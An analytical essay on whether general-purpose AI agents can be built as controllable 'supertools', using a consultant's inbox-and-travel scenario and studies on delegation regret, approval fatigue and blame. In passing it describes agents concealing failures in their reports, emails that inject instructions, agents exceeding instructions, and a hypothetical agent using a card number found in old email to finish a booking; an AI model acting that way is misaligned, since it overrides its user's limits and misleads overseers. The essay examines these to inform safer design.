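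## Can general-purpose AI agents be built as supertools?

Budget software suits such a trial because it does one job, and a manager can name most of the settings that matter. Shneiderman's usual examples of supertools, such as the phone camera, are similar.

A general-purpose AI agent takes an open goal in ordinary language, such as "sort out my trip to Lisbon", and chooses its own steps, which may include searching files, writing to strangers and spending money. Its user cannot check the settings beforehand, because most of the choices arise only as the agent works. If designers cannot make such a system into a supertool, Shneiderman's principles may still be right for cameras and pain-relief dispensers, but they would be little help with the AI products that companies are now most eager to sell.

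### From "I" to "agent"

Shneiderman's first objection to chatbots was to their use of "I". In 2023 he noticed that ChatGPT had turned down a request with the words "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." According to a New York Times article that FlowingData quotes, he wanted the message to "clarify responsibility" and suggested stating that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests.

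Shneiderman debated the matter that year with Michael Muller, a researcher at IBM, in *On AI Anthropomorphism*. He argued that a chatbot that says "I" misleads people about what it is and draws attention away from the company behind it. Muller was more willing to accept human-like language, partly because people already deal with many things that fall between a person and an object.

Some are stricter than Shneiderman about describing AI in human terms, and others are more permissive. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* objects even to users saying they "asked" a system something or that it "told" them the answer, which Shneiderman does not mind. AI as Normal Technology's *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here’s why* advises developers to avoid encouraging such talk, except in products such as companion chatbots, but argues that human terms are sometimes useful.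 For example, someone who thinks of an image generator as a "robot artist" may correctly predict that it will take work from artists.

Whether an agent says "I" probably matters less than the rest of its message. A user learns very little from "I declined the meeting." The message "Declined under your rule against meetings on travel days" lets her see which instruction to change if she disagrees. Adding "I" to the second message wouldn't make it much worse.

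The abstract of Shneiderman's March 2026 keynote at CHIIR, a conference on how people find and use information, describes generative AI as "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed" and recommends supertools for search. Before the conference, he wrote to Chirag Shah, who studies information seeking, that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He blamed the term "agent" for many misconceptions, because it makes computers seem human.

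*Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (Shneiderman, 2026) includes a reply from Shah. He agreed about what the machines are but thought "just a tool" might understate the practical stakes. "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know," he wrote, nor does it reduce their motivation to learn or obscure who is accountable. In his view, AI systems do all of this because people deploy them as if they had agency. He added that "supertool" captured the point well and that he wished he had used the term.

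Shneiderman proposes putting a control panel beside the chatbot's empty text box. Users would still type a request, but they would also see checkboxes for the goal, style, tone and format of the answer. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. He expects such panels to encourage people to attempt more ambitious tasks, but reports no test of this. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than a blank prompt.

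A panel like this works better for a chatbot that writes stories than for an agent that runs errands, because it clarifies the request before the work starts and an agent makes most of its choices afterwards. Ryen White, who has written about agents with Shah, touched on this after the keynote when he mentioned AI's emerging ability to tackle "long-running, complex tasks".

UIST, a conference on user interfaces, scheduled a new debate between Shneiderman and Maes for 4 November 2026. Maes is still optimistic about agents, but Rogers reports in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* that she thinks the "extremely naive" engineers building them spend too little time on the complexities of how people and computers interact.

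### An agent with an inbox and a company card

Suppose a consultant gives an agent access to her email, calendar and a company card. She tells it to clear her inbox and book a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under £600. By evening it has archived 140 messages, sent 28 replies, and booked a flight and a hotel. Shneiderman asks for designs that are comprehensible, predictable and controllable. He also wants people to be able to reverse a machine's actions, and somebody to be responsible for the result.

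The consultant can easily see what the agent did if it gives her a list, but finding out why is harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that agents' reports can conceal failures. They also describe experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A careful designer would therefore take the list from the mail server's and airline's records, which do not depend on what the agent reports.

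Predictability is a bigger problem. A camera used twice on the same settings takes much the same picture, but the agent may accept an invitation on Monday and archive a similar one on Tuesday because the wording was different or its maker updated the model overnight. A stranger can also change what the agent does by sending an email containing text that it mistakes for an instruction, whereas the person being photographed can't change a camera's settings.

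But the consultant can predict what the agent will be unable to do. If the bank caps the card at £600, the agent cannot spend more. Such a cap works like one of Shneiderman's interlocks, and it is much more dependable than a limit written in the agent's instructions because the bank enforces it whatever the agent decides.

She has good control over the trip, because dates, airports, prices and refund terms fit easily into menus. Shneiderman's examples of successful control panels include airline and hotel websites. Her inbox is harder to fit into menus, since she cannot list every kind of message in advance. She can stop the agent if she sees it going wrong. Cohoon (2026) traces the stop button to a usability rule more than 35 years old, that software should have "clearly marked exits". But the button works only while the consultant is watching, and she bought the agent so that she could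 do something else.

Some of the agent's actions are also harder for her to reverse than others. She can restore an archived message, though this may be little use if it was an invitation that has since expired. She can cancel the flight, perhaps for a fee. She cannot take back an email that a client has read. Cohoon recommends version control, which keeps earlier copies of a file so that people can return to them. That works well for programmers, whose agents mostly change files, but it can't reverse the effects of emails and payments on other people.

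### Delegation regret

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how users react to actions they cannot undo. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. Each student completed five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each one on scales from 1 to 5.

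| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, all 20 students commented that the agent had sent the message without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user regrets that the agent did more than she would have authorised, even if she accepts that it did the job well. The reaction was milder in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without mentioning it.

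It is debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to draft and send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it once written. The student still thought a person should have reviewed it, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." On this reading, people find out what they want to authorise only when they see the draft. This strengthens the case for a preview, since more careful instructions would not have replaced it.

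The cause is less clear. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. But in their high-stakes task, the assignment check, the agent only had to identify the right file, so the student could still look at it before submitting it. Students also thought the agent did worst on the email task, which could explain some of the lost trust. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate irreversibility from the other differences between the tasks.

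The students' ratings suggest that they wanted to approve one step and were content not to watch the rest. They rated the need to supervise the agent at only 2.60 for the email, which was not clearly different from their ratings for the other tasks. When asked which safeguards they would like, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

### The time it takes to check

An agent that asked permission for everything would satisfy a literal reading of human control. Suppose the consultant's agent takes 400 actions a day, counting each search, each message it files and each draft, and she needs 20 seconds to read and approve each one:

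400 × 20 seconds = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

If the agent saves her an hour and a half of work, she still loses a net 43 minutes a day by using it. Someone who did nothing but approve actions for eight hours could keep up with fewer than four such agents, while Waymo has many more cars per remote worker.

She would do better to match the check to the action.

| Action | Number a day | Check | Time |
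|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, sorting and drafting | 370 | One in ten afterwards, 20 seconds each | 12 minutes |
| Sending an email | 28 | All of them beforehand, 45 seconds each | 21 minutes |
| Booking | 2 | Both of them beforehand, 3 minutes each | 6 minutes |

This takes 39 minutes, so the agent now saves her 51, but she misses most of the small mistakes. If the agent gets about four of the 370 routine actions wrong each day, her sample has only a 34% chance of including any of them. Over five days the chance rises to about 88%. She will probably learn within a week that the agent is misfiling messages, and can then correct its instructions, but she will not find most of the misfiled messages.

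These times also assume that she pays attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one prompt after another stop looking closely at what they approve. They propose that developers add deliberate friction at the important points, and that employers train people to recognise fatigue and rotate them out of the job. Fewer prompts would also help, because a person who sees 30 requests a day is more likely to read them than one who sees 400.

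Asking questions constantly can also make an agent perform worse. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) gave an agent ten research tasks that each ran from an initial idea to a written report. It scored 0.39 without asking questions. When they let it ask the user for help and encouraged it to do so, it asked one question across all ten tasks and scored 0.36. When they required it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24.

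This was a small test with a small model, and the agent's questions received automatic replies telling it to continue. Answers from a knowledgeable person might have made some of the questions worthwhile. But the agent hardly ever asked unless it had to, even when important resources were missing, so a designer cannot simply rely on it to recognise which decisions belong to the user.

*The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, also identifies human understanding as the scarce resource when agents do most of the work. In an experiment it describes, several agents spent two weeks building a large piece of software with little human involvement. They got stuck in loops when every intermediate result had to be perfect, and made progress once they could leave flaws to fix later. That approach is reasonable for software that hasn't been released, but it would be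 a poor way to send prices to clients.

### Who gets the blame

In 1995 Maes predicted that "people will question who is responsible for the actions of an agent." Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked members of the public about a story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts and takes money. They varied who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the means. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

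In one version of the story, the AI was a single system. In another, a language model planned the steps and a second component, which Carro and Lagnado call an "agentic tool", carried them out.

| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single system, user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Single system, user chose the goal and AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
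| Single system, AI chose both | 49 | 73 |
| Agentic tool, user chose the goal and the hacking | 93 | 50 |
| Agentic tool, user chose only the goal | 28 | 79 |

The agentic tool therefore drew much more blame when the AI chose the means. People seem to have blamed whoever decided on the crime, rather than blaming an AI more simply because it had more agency. The user's intentions differed between the two stories. In one he orders a theft, and in the other he asks for money and the AI steals it, so he has done much less wrong. With the single system, blame also stayed level when the AI chose the goal as well as the means.

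The user's blame rating fell from 50 to 28 when the story divided the AI into two parts, even though his actions were the same. Adding the company that developed the AI also lowered the user's rating but hardly changed the AI's. This should worry anyone who wants clear responsibility, because real agents often combine one company's model with another's software. Each extra party may make the user look less responsible, while people still assign part of the blame to a machine that cannot compensate anyone.

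These are opinions about a story, and a court or an employer could reasonably disagree. The consultant's company could settle most of this beforehand. She would answer for the emails and bookings she approved, her employer for the permissions it gave the agent, and the agent's maker for any case where the agent got past a limit the maker had promised to enforce. This is more complicated than having one owner for each tool, but each party would answer only for what it could have prevented.

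### Why tools turn into agents

Some researchers have hoped to avoid these problems by building AI that never acts. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known proposal in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car.

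A tool in this sense would show the consultant the five best flights and let her book one. Karnofsky's definition is narrower than Shneiderman's, since a supertool may do a lot of work by itself. A Mars rover would count as an agent under Karnofsky's definition and arguably as a supertool under Shneiderman's.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. They would sell better, because having a person approve each step is slow and expensive, and a company that removes this step can undercut one that doesn't. They would also become more capable, because a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run or how long to think can learn more efficiently than one that waits for people to make those choices.

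The commercial half of this prediction has held up well. Turning a tool into an agent was also technically easy. O'Donnell describes agents as "AI tools programmed to work in a loop until they achieve a goal". Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents is real, but a customer with a tool that recommends flights can turn it into an agent in an afternoon by adding a program that books the first recommendation and reports what happened.

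Branwen's argument about learning is weaker against supertools than against Karnofsky's tools, because a company can train a system by letting it act, then sell it with a step where the customer approves payments. The argument about cost is stronger, since every approval takes time. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, reject the assumption that AI inherently favours automation. They attribute the focus on automation to economic incentives and the culture of computer science, and argue that AI could develop in ways that add more to what workers can do. Incentives and cultures can change, but a firm may lose customers while it waits for them to.

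In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would try to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an honest estimate of its uncertainty.

Bengio and colleagues accept that other people will keep building agents, so they also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guard. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The guard would act as an interlock that can handle situations nobody listed in advance. It need not disrupt the consultant's work much. If it wrongly stopped 2% of her 28 emails a day, it would interrupt her about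 once every two days.

It would help her less with ordinary mistakes, such as an email that quotes last year's price, because the proposal is aimed mainly at catastrophes. The guard would also have no information about a discount she had agreed on over the telephone. Someone could connect the Scientist AI to a program that acts on its answers, as with Karnofsky's tool, so its safety depends partly on who controls it.

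### Coworkers for sale

By 2025, thousands of start-ups and large technology companies were advertising agents, according to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025). Many sellers use the language of employment. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has talked of workplaces of "digital humans", and O'Donnell notes that companies advertise their agents as having the flexibility and cognitive power of people. A buyer can learn from such phrases whose salary the product might replace, but much less about what the product may do without permission.

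The companies also have reason to want products that seem human. Lionel Robert, whose warnings about human-like robots Shneiderman has used, told the New York Times that dependence on chatbots is a problem but is "good for business" (Hindi, 2025, *Robert*). Apart from any effect on how managers check an agent's work, marketing it as an "employee" could do harm by persuading companies to give it a new employee's access to email and files when it needs only a small part of that access.

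Workers often want something more specific from AI than a colleague. O'Donnell describes a Stanford project that asked 1,500 workers in 104 jobs what AI could usefully do for them. Law clerks wanted help checking that their cases were making adequate progress. Sales representatives did not want an agent to verify customers' credit ratings, although technical experts had considered that task very suitable for one. The tool the clerks wanted would make a good supertool because it would have a clear purpose and a result they could check.

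Microsoft sells agents and has also published the company statement closest to Shneiderman's principles. In November 2025 Microsoft AI, the division that builds its in-house models, said it wanted advanced systems that "tend towards the domain specific", without high degrees of autonomy. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes the draft as a set of behavioural boundaries for the in-house models. It runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft bans certain actions outright and that Microsoft has asked for comments on it.

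THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing the task. The code requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

The consultant's trip shows why the order matters. Suppose the cheapest flight and hotel together cost £640. An agent that put finishing first might charge the hotel to another card whose number it found in an old email. An agent that followed the code would stop and tell her that it could not book the trip for £600. She might be annoyed, especially if the fare went up before she read the message, but she would still get to decide whether to spend the extra £40.

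BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) presents the draft as a sign of growing concern across the industry. The concern is justified, since both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in 2026 in which their agents had exceeded their instructions. But when Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training. The draft also covers only Microsoft's own models, so it would not protect a customer whose agent runs on another company's model. A buyer would learn more from a test that counts how often an agent stops at a limit and how often it finds a way around it.

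### How far the tool model stretches

Designers could restrict agents until they fit Shneiderman's principles as well as a camera does. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote about approval fatigue, favours something like this. She told the New York Times that AI is most promising when people "focus on specific tasks, as opposed to trying to make an everything machine." A travel-booking agent restricted in this way would have a form for dates and prices, a button to confirm the booking and no access to email.

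Such a product would be easy to understand and test. But it would miss the conference organisers' email offering a discounted hotel, so the consultant would have to pass that information on herself. This hardly matters for one trip, but over hundreds of small jobs it would remove much of the reason for having a general-purpose agent. Branwen's argument suggests that many customers would buy the less restricted product. Restriction makes the most sense for tasks where mistakes could do serious harm, such as moving large sums or prescribing drugs, and where a regulator can hold every seller to the same rules.

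Designers could also let the agent choose its own steps while people set its goals and permissions and check its logs. Pochampally and colleagues recommend a version of this. The agent would preview any action that is irreversible or visible to others. Users would set permissions for each kind of action, as they do for apps on a phone. A log would show which files the agent had touched, and the display would distinguish the agent's advice from its actions. The researchers warn that too many settings may lead people to allow everything or nothing, so the defaults would matter a great deal.

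This is consistent with how Shneiderman treats aircraft engines and hospital dispensers, where people set the limits and review the results without approving every adjustment. But it weakens one of his principles, because the consultant can no longer predict what the agent will do, only what it cannot do. Control and automation also no longer look independent, because with each new permission she saves time by giving up a decision. She can still make that exchange knowingly, and for one kind of action at a time.

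Another response is to accept that the tool model doesn't fit agents like these. The Google researchers who studied the Team Agent took this view and proposed treating such systems as a new kind of participant in an organisation. They have a point about agents that watch a team's conversations and act without a request, since nobody is using such an agent when it acts. Shah's remark about the hammer also suggests this.

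However, giving up the word "tool" would not require anyone to treat the machine as responsible. The law has long made people pay for damage by their animals, even though a farmer does not choose each step her bull takes. A company could treat an agent as something much less predictable than a tool and still answer for everything it does. But the company would lose Shneiderman's assurance that the person who answers for the machine also controls it.

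Moving control to goals, permissions and logs seems the best of these answers for most office work, but only where the permissions limit the damage. A designer can check this by asking what is the worst thing the agent could do within its limits. If the bank caps the agent's card at £600, the worst outcome is a useless £600 trip. The consultant might accept that risk in advance, and the agent can then work much like a supertool for booking, even if she never learns why it preferred one airline.

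Permission to send email has no such limit. An agent with that permission could offer a client a ruinous price, forward a confidential file or resign on her behalf. Capping the number of messages would not help, because a single message could do any of this. Restricting the agent to certain recipients would help a little, and a guard like Bengio's might stop the worst messages, but neither would catch a polite, plausible reply that was wrong. For now, the agent should write the replies and leave her to send them, which takes her about 21 minutes a day for 28 replies.
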